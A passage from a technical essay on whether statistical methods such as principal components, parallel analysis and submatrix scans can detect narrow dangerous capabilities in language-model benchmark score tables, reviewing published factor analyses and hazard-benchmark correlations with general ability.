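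Splitting the benchmarks into questions doesn't make the factor larger. Averaging 250 questions divides their independent noise by √250, so a loading of 0.5 on a benchmark corresponds to about 0.032 on each question. The four hazard benchmarks contain 1,000 questions, and the sum of their squared loadings is still 1. That was above the threshold of 0.63 when the columns were benchmarks, but the threshold rises to about 10 when they are questions. For the factor to exceed it, each hazard question would need a loading above 0.1. If half the models answer a question correctly, a loading of 0.1 means that the chance of success rises by five percentage points for each standard deviation of ability.

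The averages do better because the analyst has added information about which questions belong together. But that grouping may not match the narrow ability. If only a few questions in each benchmark require the ability, averaging dilutes their effect. With 250 questions per benchmark, using individual questions as columns works better only if the ability affects fewer than about 16 questions in each benchmark (the square root of 250). A dozen exploit-development questions scattered through each general coding benchmark would meet this condition.

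### What these calculations assume

All of these numbers depend on the noise being independent across cells, which is not true of real scores, as a later section discusses. They also depend on the noise being equally large in every column. *Detecting Spectral Breaks in Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) describes this as the standard theoretical model, in which a few large eigenvalues sit on top of "isotropic" noise. An analyst can bring real scores closer to this model by dividing each column by its noise standard deviation, but first has to estimate that standard deviation, for example by running the benchmark several times.

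Baik and colleagues proved their theorem for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many rows as columns, and only conjectured the same threshold for real data, so the theorem doesn't cover the suites of 400 benchmarks and 10,000 questions. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi cover real data and tables of any shape. Their results hold for any factor direction if the noise is Gaussian, but otherwise require a random direction, with no special relation to particular columns. Answers to single questions are either right or wrong, so the data are far from Gaussian and the threshold of 10 is only an approximation.

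Removing the general factor also removes part of the narrow one. If all 40 benchmarks load equally on the general factor, a narrow factor on four of them overlaps with it by 4/40, so about a tenth of the narrow factor is lost. Its size s falls from 1 to 0.9, and its predicted eigenvalue falls from 2.80 to 2.74. This reduction is small, but it moves the eigenvalue from just above the cut-off of 2.77 to just below it.

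The calculations also assume a full table. *High‐dimensional principal component analysis with heterogeneous missingness* starts from the simplest alternative, in which every cell has the same chance p of being present, regardless of its contents. If the analyst fills the gaps with zeros, the factor's size relative to the noise falls from s to about ps, which raises the threshold to √(B/M)/p. For a full table the size of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, the threshold is 1.26, and six benchmarks with loadings of 0.5 would exceed it. At that table's actual fill rate of 23.3%, the threshold is about 5.4, and exceeding it takes 22 such benchmarks. This is probably optimistic, because developers choose which results to publish, so the gaps are not random.

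### An ability that only a few models have

So far the narrow ability has varied across all 100 models. A new dangerous capability may instead appear in only one model or a handful. Suppose m models score d noise standard deviations higher than expected on k benchmarks, and nothing else in the table changes.

The shift forms a block of mk cells, each containing d. As a matrix, this block has a single non-zero singular value, d√(mk). Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's threshold for singular values, in these units, is

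d√(mk) > (MB)^(1/4).

This is the same threshold as before, because a factor of size s has a singular value of √(Ms). For 100 models and 40 benchmarks, the right-hand side is 7.95. If one model has the ability and five benchmarks measure it, d must exceed 7.95/√5, or about 3.6. If ten models have it, d only needs to exceed about 1.1. Subtracting the column averages raises the ten-model threshold to 1.2, because those models' higher scores also raise the averages.

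An analyst who chose five benchmarks before seeing the scores could instead test a model by averaging its residuals on those five. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, so a shift of d gives an expected z-score (the average divided by this standard deviation) of d√5. A shift of 1.34 gives an expected z-score of 3, which noise alone reaches about once in 740 tests.

Principal components therefore need a shift almost three times as large as the test on named benchmarks does. For a single model, d√k is both the block's singular value and the test's expected z-score. When the shift is just large enough for a component to start to reflect the ability, the test would give a z-score of about 8.

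A shift of exactly 1.34 exceeds the threshold of z = 3 only half the time. Detecting the model nine times out of ten requires a shift of 1.9. Someone who tests all 100 models should also use a stricter threshold. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the whole table near 1% requires z = 3.7, which raises the shift needed for a 50% chance of detection to 1.7. All of these shifts are still well below 3.6.

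The gap is wider in a table the size of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's. Suppose one of 84 models gains eight points on two hazard benchmarks out of 133, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as on the coding benchmark in the invented table. The gain is then 3.6 standard deviations on each benchmark, and a test on the two benchmarks gives an expected z of 5.1. The threshold for principal components is 10.3, even with no missing cells. The model would have to gain 16 points on each benchmark before principal components could detect the change.

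### Searching when nobody knows where to look

A test for a capability specified in advance doesn't help find one that nobody expected. Principal components are one of several ways to search a table of scores without knowing what to look for, but they often work poorly when the capability affects only a small block of the table.

The simplest alternative to principal components is to look at the largest residual. In a table of 4,000 cells, noise alone produces a residual above 4.1 about one time in ten. If one model is shifted on five benchmarks, principal components begin to carry information only when the shift reaches 3.6. At that size, at least one of the model's five shifted cells exceeds 4.1 more than 80% of the time.

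One can also search for a whole block of high scores. Butucea and Ingster (2013), in *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix*, worked out how large the shift in the block's scores must be for any method to detect it. Their test combines the sum of all the cells, which works when the block covers a large part of the table, with a scan statistic for smaller blocks. To compute the scan statistic, they add up the cells in each possible block of the given size, divide each sum by the square root of the number of cells in the block, and take the largest result. If there are G possible blocks, noise alone rarely pushes this above √(2 ln G).

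For one model and five benchmarks out of 40, there are 658,008 possible sets of benchmarks and 100 models, so G is about 66 million and the limit is 6.0. The required shift is 6.0/√5 = 2.7, halfway between the shifts required by the named test and by principal components. The search is easy to carry out, because the best five benchmarks for any model are its five highest residuals. If the analyst doesn't know how many benchmarks the ability affects, Butucea and Ingster's correction for trying every size raises the required shift to about 3.2 for a 100 by 40 table, though they show that this increase becomes negligible in the limit of very large tables.

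For ten models and five benchmarks, the same calculation gives a required shift of 1.3, slightly more than the 1.1 needed for principal components. But the scan limit is conservative, and the component threshold marks only the point where the components start to carry information, so the two methods are probably about equal for a block of this size. Principal components perform worst when the block is very small.

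Butucea and Ingster checked their theory on simulated tables. They held the false alarm rate at 1%, raised the scores in one block and repeated the test 100 times. They couldn't try every block, so they started from random rows, picked the columns with the highest sums in those rows, then the rows with the highest sums in those columns, and kept alternating until the total stopped rising. They repeated this search from 10,000 starting points. The miss rate was about one half near the predicted shift and fell quickly for larger shifts. The table compares four of their predictions with other thresholds, calculated from the formulas above and from their result for blocks of adjacent cells.

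| Table and block | Principal components | Search over all blocks (Butucea and Ingster) | Search over adjacent rows and columns | Block named in advance, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 200, 5 × 5 | 2.83 | 1.72 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 200 × 200, 10 × 10 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 500 × 500, 5 × 5 | 4.47 | 1.92 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 500 × 500, 20 × 20 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The fourth column is the most useful for benchmark suites. It applies when the rows and columns have a meaningful order, so the search only has to consider blocks of neighbouring cells. If an analyst sorts models by release date and benchmarks by subject, a cyber ability that arrives with one generation of models should form roughly such a block. The analyst doesn't have to guess which ability will appear or when, and the shift needed for detection is still close to what a test specified in advance would need.

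Butucea and Ingster's method still works under some departures from the ideal case. The shift can differ from cell to cell, since only the block's total matters, and the analyst can estimate the noise variance from the table as long as no single cell dominates the block. A version for yes-or-no data measures the shift in units of the standard deviation of one answer, but it assumes that every question is equally hard when the ability is absent, which is untrue of real benchmarks.

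Computing time can be a further obstacle. *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (Ma and Wu, 2015) considers a p × p table containing a block of p^α rows and columns whose entries are shifted upward. (Here α describes the size of the block, not the strength of a factor.) If α is above 2/3, a fast method does essentially as well as any method could. Below 2/3, every fast method needs a much larger shift than an exhaustive search does. This result depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about the planted clique problem, which is that no fast method can detect a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

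Five benchmarks out of 40 and ten models out of 100 both fall below the 2/3 line, but a table this small can be searched exhaustively. A computer can go through all 658,008 sets of five benchmarks, add up each model's five residuals and pick the ten highest models within seconds. With 50 unknown questions among 10,000, there are about 10^135 possible sets, which is too many to search, and Ma and Wu's result makes it unlikely that a fast method would work as well. Labelling the questions by the skill they require makes most of that search unnecessary.

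## How many factors do analyses of real benchmark scores find?

The thresholds in the last section assume the size of the noise is known. With a real score matrix, an analyst must decide from the eigenvalues alone how many of them reflect factors. Published analyses of language-model benchmarks have kept between one and eight factors, partly because the analysts used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

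Analysts usually standardise the scores first, dividing each column by its standard deviation so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Every column then has variance one, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

The most informal rule, which Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966, is to keep the factors before the "elbow" in the scree plot, where the curve changes from steep to gentle. For the invented table of six models, this rule gives one factor. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, two people may see the elbow in different places.

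Henry Kaiser's 1960 rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above one, because a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single benchmark does. If the scores in a table of 100 models and 40 benchmarks were only independent noise, about 17 of the 40 eigenvalues would still be above one, and an analyst who followed the rule would report about 17 factors.

### Parallel analysis

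In 1965 John Horn proposed comparing the real eigenvalues with those of random tables of the same size. Horn drew the random tables from a bell curve. In a popular later version, the analyst makes them by shuffling the real scores:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Shuffle the scores within each column, separately for each column. Each benchmark keeps its own spread of scores, but one model's maths score may now sit beside another model's coding score, so the columns correlate only by chance.
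3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffling, often about 20 times.
4. Keep the first factor if the largest real eigenvalue exceeds a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the largest shuffled ones.
5. Compare the second real eigenvalue with the second shuffled ones, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

If the analyst shuffles the table 19 times and counts a factor only when the real eigenvalue exceeds all 19 shuffled ones, a table of pure noise has a one in 20 chance of showing a factor.

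People relied on parallel analysis for decades because it did well in simulations. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that it works under certain conditions. Shuffling breaks up the pattern a factor produces but leaves independent noise looking much the same. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled tables therefore estimates the largest noise eigenvalue, and the method keeps the factors whose eigenvalues are clearly above it.

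One condition is that each factor loads on more than a few columns. If a factor affects only one column, shuffling that column doesn't change the factor's size, so the factor counts as noise. Dobriban measures how concentrated the loadings λ are by the ratio (Σλ⁴)^(1/4) / (Σλ²)^(1/2), which must go to zero as the table grows. For k equal loadings the ratio is k^(−1/4), which is 1 for one benchmark, 0.84 for two and 0.54 for twelve. A factor that loads on only two hazard benchmarks is therefore close to the single-column case, which the proof has to exclude.

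The proof also requires the number of columns (benchmarks) to be large compared with the number of rows (models), or at least to grow in proportion to it. Most matrices of model scores have several times as many models as benchmarks, and Dobriban found in simulations that parallel analysis does not always work when there are relatively few columns.

### How a dominant factor hides weaker ones

Shuffling removes the correlations from a table but keeps each column's variance. If one factor accounts for most of that variance, its share becomes noise in the shuffled tables and makes the cut-off for every later factor too high. Dobriban named this effect shadowing.

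The general factor had already been removed from the last section's table of 100 models and 40 benchmarks. Suppose instead that it is still there, with a loading of 5 on every benchmark, so that each column has a variance of 25 + 1 = 26. The shuffled tables then look like noise with 26 times the true noise variance, so their largest eigenvalue is near 26 × 2.66 = 69, and their second is only a little lower. The narrow factor on four hazard benchmarks has an eigenvalue of 2.80, far below both. Standardising the columns doesn't help, because it shrinks the narrow factor as much as the cut-off.

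Dobriban roughly estimates that parallel analysis misses a factor when its strength (the square root of the variance it contributes) is less than about 1/√M + 1/√B of the combined strength of all the factors. This threshold is 26% for 100 models and 40 benchmarks, and 39% for 96 models and 12 benchmarks. Both thresholds are high for a narrow ability, because general capability also contributes to the combined strength.

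Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, simulated the effect in tables with 500 rows and 300 columns. They replaced the shuffling with a cut-off calculated from random-matrix theory, which gives nearly the same answer. On their scale, a lone factor became detectable at a strength of about 2. They held one factor's strength at 6 and raised a second factor's from 6 to 70. The method found both until the stronger factor reached about 30, and by 40 it consistently missed the weaker one.

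Their remedy is deflation. Once the first factor passes the cut-off, they subtract its estimated contribution from the table, recalculate the cut-off and check the remaining factors against it. In the simulations, this recovered the weaker factor, but the number of factors kept varied more between tables.

On real data, deflation can keep far too many factors, because each subtraction lowers the cut-off for the next one. Dobriban and Owen tried several methods on genetic data, with 1,043 people as rows and 9,730 genetic markers as columns. Ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 factors, the calculated cut-off kept 122, and deflation kept all 1,042 components in the table. A stricter version of deflation, which keeps only factors whose directions it can estimate well, kept four, although plots showed structure in at least the first eight. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under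 Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that the improved variants, including deflation, still suffer from shadowing.

### What the published analyses found

The earliest studies of language models appeared in 2023 and 2024. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and kept three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Ruan and colleagues (2024), who wanted to predict performance on new tasks, found that three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in their table. That figure measures how well three numbers can summarise each model's scores, but it doesn't test whether the second and third components exceed noise.

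Later work starts from the same strong correlations. Across benchmarks compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. The medians for pairs within a subject category and pairs across categories are 0.68 and 0.79, but Epoch's summary and methods note are inconsistent about which is which. Either way, subject makes little difference. Some pairs may have as few as five models in common, and with five models chance alone produces a rank correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

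Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component has positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks and captures about half the variance. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline and the rest are consistent with noise. The second component has positive weights on tests in which a model carries out a task on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (−0.26). The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness", and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

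Epoch's analysis discusses two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Claudiness is mild evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If the second explanation is right, a developer that invested heavily in cyber skills could produce a cyber factor in the same way. But Claudiness was only a borderline component, even with several models from one developer tested on several related benchmarks.

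Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept the most factors, eight, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarisation, dialogue, and legal and medical questions, and averaged each score over three prompts. They named each factor after the tasks that loaded most heavily on it, with two language models suggesting names. The eight factors include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning.

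Kearns used a much longer table, with 4,395 openly available models as rows and 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, as columns. The subtasks range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, or six after an adjustment for model size. One of the five still accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared.

Two studies of newer models, both using scores from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, kept only one factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that every benchmark loaded strongly on this factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With standardised scores, the square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance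 that the factor explains, so the factor left between 11% and 41% of each benchmark's variance unexplained. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional and agentic work form a separate factor, using hypotheses and cut-offs fixed before the analysis.

| Analysis | Models × benchmarks | Rule | Result | Hazard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 benchmarks, gaps filled by estimates | Parallel analysis | 1 factor with about half the total variance, and a borderline second | None among those with most of the weight |
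| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors | No factor for a hazardous skill |
| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance | 0 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor with 75% of the total variance | 0 |
| Zhu | 96 × 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor; the first component has 79.4% of the total variance | 0 |

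### Why the counts differ

Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers on the same data. In Zhu's table, parallel analysis, the Kaiser rule and the scree plot all gave one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters, selected four. Maimon and colleagues got eight factors using the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above one. That rule is lenient for a table of that shape, because pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns would have about 18 eigenvalues above one, the largest near 3.4. The later of the eight factors therefore need evidence beyond their eigenvalues. Maimon and colleagues report that the structure held up when they changed the tasks and models, which provides some support.

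The number of models changes the cut-off too. With 19 columns, noise produces a largest eigenvalue of about 1.14 when there are 4,395 models and about 2.1 when there are 96. Some of Kearns's five factors might well have fallen below the cut-off in a table with as few models as Zhu's, even though the models' abilities would have been just as varied.

The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on its choice of benchmarks, because it can't find a factor for a skill that none of them measure. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks, mostly hard tests of reasoning, science and coding, on which developers all compete. Maimon and colleagues included summarisation and ethical judgement, where a model can do well for other reasons.

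A wide span of models makes the general factor look stronger. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, so they correlate at 0.8. If we keep only recent models, and the standard deviation of their general ability is half as large, its variance falls to a quarter while the noise stays the same, and the correlation drops to 0.5. Epoch AI's scores for METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete, cover such a span, from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank similarly on almost any test. Krakauer's comparison of successive periods, covered in a later section, is relevant to the same problem.

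Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so 96 models were too few to measure the drop precisely. Parallel analysis still kept one factor.

Analysts must also choose how to handle missing scores. Zhu used only complete rows, which reduced 421 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting) to 96. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This method is reasonable for estimating general capability, but it makes a narrow one harder to find. If a model's cyber score is missing and its other scores are ordinary, the method gives it an ordinary cyber score.

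The result depends more on assumptions when the table is sparser. A 2026 Bayesian version of Epoch's index has four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Its table includes human test-takers and two hazard benchmarks, WMDP Biology and WMDP Chemistry, which test knowledge relevant to weapons. Only 6% of the cells contain scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the developers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve, so the number four is partly a modelling decision.

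Rescaling the scores can make the first factor look more or less dominant. A logit transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When Kearns used one that also allowed for guessing, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 72% to 41%, and a second factor accounted for 37%. In Zhu's data, a logit transformation raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. These percentages depend on the scoring scale as well as the models, so comparing them across studies means little.

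Rotating the factors changes their interpretation but not their number. A varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors solutions in which each benchmark has large loadings on only a few of them. If the table has a strong general factor, varimax spreads it over several factors, so that none looks general. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. Zhu used an oblique rotation, and two of the three pairs of factors in an exploratory solution correlated at 0.67 and 0.72. Maimon and colleagues kept their factors uncorrelated, so the fact that none of their eight skills dominates is not evidence against a general factor.

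### What does keeping one factor rule out?

The tables of Kearns, Haznitrama and colleagues, and Zhu contain no hazard benchmarks, so their results cannot show directly whether a dangerous capability would separate from general ability, but they do show how large a second factor would have to be.

The eigenvalues in Zhu's table add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second had to exceed 1.57, or 64% of that remainder, to count as a factor, but it was 0.91. The one-factor result therefore concerns broad abilities, because it rules out a second component with more than about 13% of the total variance.

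Suppose two of the twelve columns were hazard benchmarks that measured a narrow ability perfectly, so that all their variance came from general ability and the narrow one together. Let general ability account for 80% of the variance on each of the other ten, with independent noise making up the rest. If general ability accounts for a share g of the variance on the two hazard benchmarks, the second eigenvalue is

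(10.2 − √(38.44 + 64g)) / 2.

The second eigenvalue exceeds 1.57 only if g is below 0.18. At g = 0.5, where the narrow ability accounts for half the variation in the hazard scores, it is 0.90, so an analyst using the same rule would report a single factor.

Zhu's own second eigenvalue is almost the same size, and it may not be noise. The eleven leftover eigenvalues average 0.22. If they came from independent noise of equal size in every column, the largest should be around 0.4, less than half of what Zhu found. Shadowing plausibly explains why parallel analysis rejected it. The second eigenvalue could also be large because one benchmark has a lot of variation of its own, without any shared ability. One of the four work-related benchmarks, the tool-use test τ²-Bench, stood apart from the others when Zhu grouped the columns by similarity.

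There is better evidence that the table contains more than one dimension. After adjusting for release date, Zhu extracted three factors, although parallel analysis didn't support that number. All four work-related benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. Two other benchmarks, one of hard terminal coding tasks and one of broad knowledge, also loaded strongly on it, so it isn't purely a factor for paid work.

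Zhu also predicted each work-related benchmark from the other eleven, re-estimating the factors each time without the models whose scores were being predicted. A model's average score explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037 on standardised scores (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The reduction averaged 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks. It depended on using linear methods, since methods based on decision trees fitted the work-related scores less well and did better with the single average. An analyst who stopped at parallel analysis would have missed this structure, even though it involved a third of the benchmarks in the table, a far larger share than hazard tests usually make up.

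## Do dangerous capabilities follow general capability or vary on their own?

The factor analyses in the last section included few or no hazard benchmarks, so they could not compare hazardous skill with general ability. Other researchers who have made that comparison mostly find that the two rise together. Whether this is reassuring depends on why they do, since a skill that has only happened to keep pace with the others could stop doing so.

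### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI calls the two explanations of the general factor from the last section "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, one ability improves everything, so a model that gets better at mathematics and coding will also get better at exploit development, whether or not anyone wants it to. Under the contingent explanation, developers improve many separate abilities side by side, and a hazardous skill would grow only if somebody trained for it or for something close to it.

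For cyber skills, a lot counts as "close to it". Customers pay for models that find and fix bugs, and finding a bug is also the first step in exploiting it. Cyber-offence could therefore rise with general scores even in a contingent world where no developer aimed for it.

A score matrix barely distinguishes the two worlds. In a deep world, the score of model m on benchmark b is λ(b)f(m) + e(m, b), as before. For a contingent world, let g(m) be the effort a developer puts into every ability alike, and let d(m, b) be the extra effort, positive or negative, that goes into the ability behind benchmark b. The score is then

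λ(b)[g(m) + d(m, b)] + e(m, b).

If the extra efforts are unrelated to each other and to g, the covariance of benchmarks b and c is λ(b)λ(c) times the variance of g. This is the deep world's formula with f renamed g. The extra effort adds only to each benchmark's own variance, and an analyst can't distinguish it from noise there. When several benchmarks share extra effort, it also affects their covariance, as the borderline "Claudiness" component may show.

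If a developer stopped working on one ability and kept working on the rest, the score for the neglected ability would show whether it follows general capability. The score would keep rising if it does, and stall if the ability depends on targeted work. Tables of released models contain few clean examples of this, because leading developers compete on most of the same abilities.

Epoch AI suggests instead finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with general capability. But people outside the companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the selection. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is, though that training might still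 improve performance on other tasks.

### Hazardous knowledge beside ordinary benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and took the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's value on this component as its capabilities score, then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark.

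The safety benchmarks included WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has multiple-choice questions about hazardous material in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a model scores higher on WMDP by answering fewer questions correctly. These scores had correlations with general capability of −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity, which means that more capable models tended to answer more of the questions correctly. The correlations with training compute were about as strong, from −0.83 to −0.91.

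Ordinary benchmarks give a sense of how high these figures are. In the same data, pairs of capabilities benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. If a thirteenth benchmark correlated at 0.675 with each of the other twelve, its correlation with their average would be

12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81.

WMDP therefore behaved much like an ordinary benchmark. The method doesn't produce this result for every measure. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) correlated with the capabilities score at only −0.28 to −0.43.

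*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, found the same relationship using a different method. It uses answers to individual questions to estimate several abilities for each model, the difficulty of each question, and how well each question separates stronger from weaker models on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 openly available models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The fit produced two dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

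WMDP correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and at only 0.21 with safety. The first correlation is again negative because models score higher when they lack or withhold dangerous knowledge. In absolute terms, WMDP correlated more strongly with general reasoning than the science benchmark GPQA (0.81) or the mathematics benchmark MATH (0.70) did.

The 0.89 is probably a little too high, because WMDP's own questions helped determine the reasoning dimension. Ren and colleagues avoided this by leaving WMDP out of their component. BenchMIRT was also unlikely to find a separate dimension for hazardous knowledge, because only one of the 16 benchmarks, WMDP, was built to measure it. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

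A larger weakness is that both studies depend on WMDP. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes its questions as textbook-like and often similar to a science quiz. A model that can recall a wide range of published text should do well on such questions, so the high correlation may reflect their format more than dangerous capability. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real risk because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

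### Virology scores over time

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and what to change. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

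Later scores come from several sources, including TakeOverBench's page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks results by release date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test.

| Model | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeOverBench |
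| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 28% | TakeOverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |

People who work on these tests tend to see the rise as part of a general one. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reports that trends in other domains seem to match those in biology. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the results should not be surprising, since models have improved in every scientific subject that people test, including virology.

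This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two scores that rise over the same two years will correlate, whatever the cause. The exceptions are more informative, but they don't establish a separate virology ability. GPT-4.5 scored lower than a model four months older, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than o3, which was five months older. However, newer models aren't always more capable, and refusals can also lower a score. To settle the question, we would need to compare each model's virology score with its general ability.

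### Forecasting a cyber benchmark from general ability

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general ability predicts scores on single benchmarks. It used 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, fitting curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predictions from the first principal component, computed without the benchmark being predicted, had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points for Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

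They then forecast scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks meant to represent real professional work. Few frontier models had results on all the benchmarks in the component, so they used Arena ratings. They fitted a straight line from release date to the rating of the best models, and an S-shaped curve from rating to Cybench score. This predicted a score of 55% for January 2026 with a simple set of tools and prompts, and 66% with the best set people had built. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best systems to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

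Only the step from rating to Cybench score concerns the relationship between cyber skill and general ability. Suppose models reach 90% on Cybench a year earlier than forecast. If their general ratings also reach the forecast level a year early, cyber skill has followed general ability, and the forecast was wrong about the speed of general progress. If the ratings rise on schedule, cyber skill is higher than forecast for models with those ratings. We can't tell these cases apart by comparing only Cybench scores with forecast dates. The same problem arises in judging the jump in cyber ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the next section discusses.

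A model's score also depends on the tools around it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public set-up for that model. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, so a residual of 29 points on an agentic hazard benchmark could come from the effort testers put into the tools.

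### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves unexplained

Suppose a hazard benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the general factor, about as closely as WMDP does. General ability then explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in hazard scores and leaves 19% unexplained. The standard deviation of the unexplained part is √0.19 ≈ 0.436 times that of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

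If the residuals are normally distributed, about one model in 44 would then score at least 13 points higher than its general ability predicts, or about two in a table of 84. Such a model, even with only average general ability, would score higher on the hazard benchmark than four-fifths of the others.

A single exceptional model hardly changes the correlation. Suppose one of the 84 models, again average in general ability, gains 30 points on the hazard benchmark. This adds about 5% to the variance of the hazard scores and lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.88. An analyst would conclude from either number that hazardous skill follows general ability closely.

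This doesn't show that the 19% contains a real skill, since luck and quirks of the test contribute to it. A second hazard benchmark helps separate skill from these other causes. If two hazard benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they correlate at 0.95 instead, they share another 0.14, which is about three-quarters of the 0.19 that general ability left unexplained. Independent noise can't explain that shared part, but a hazardous skill or a common question format could.

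### Questions about specific hazards

*FUSE* allows a comparison within one subject. It tests 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. It classes 304 of the questions as specific to a hazard and a narrower set of 138 as enabling, meaning closer to what someone would need for misuse. Most of the rest cover ordinary science.

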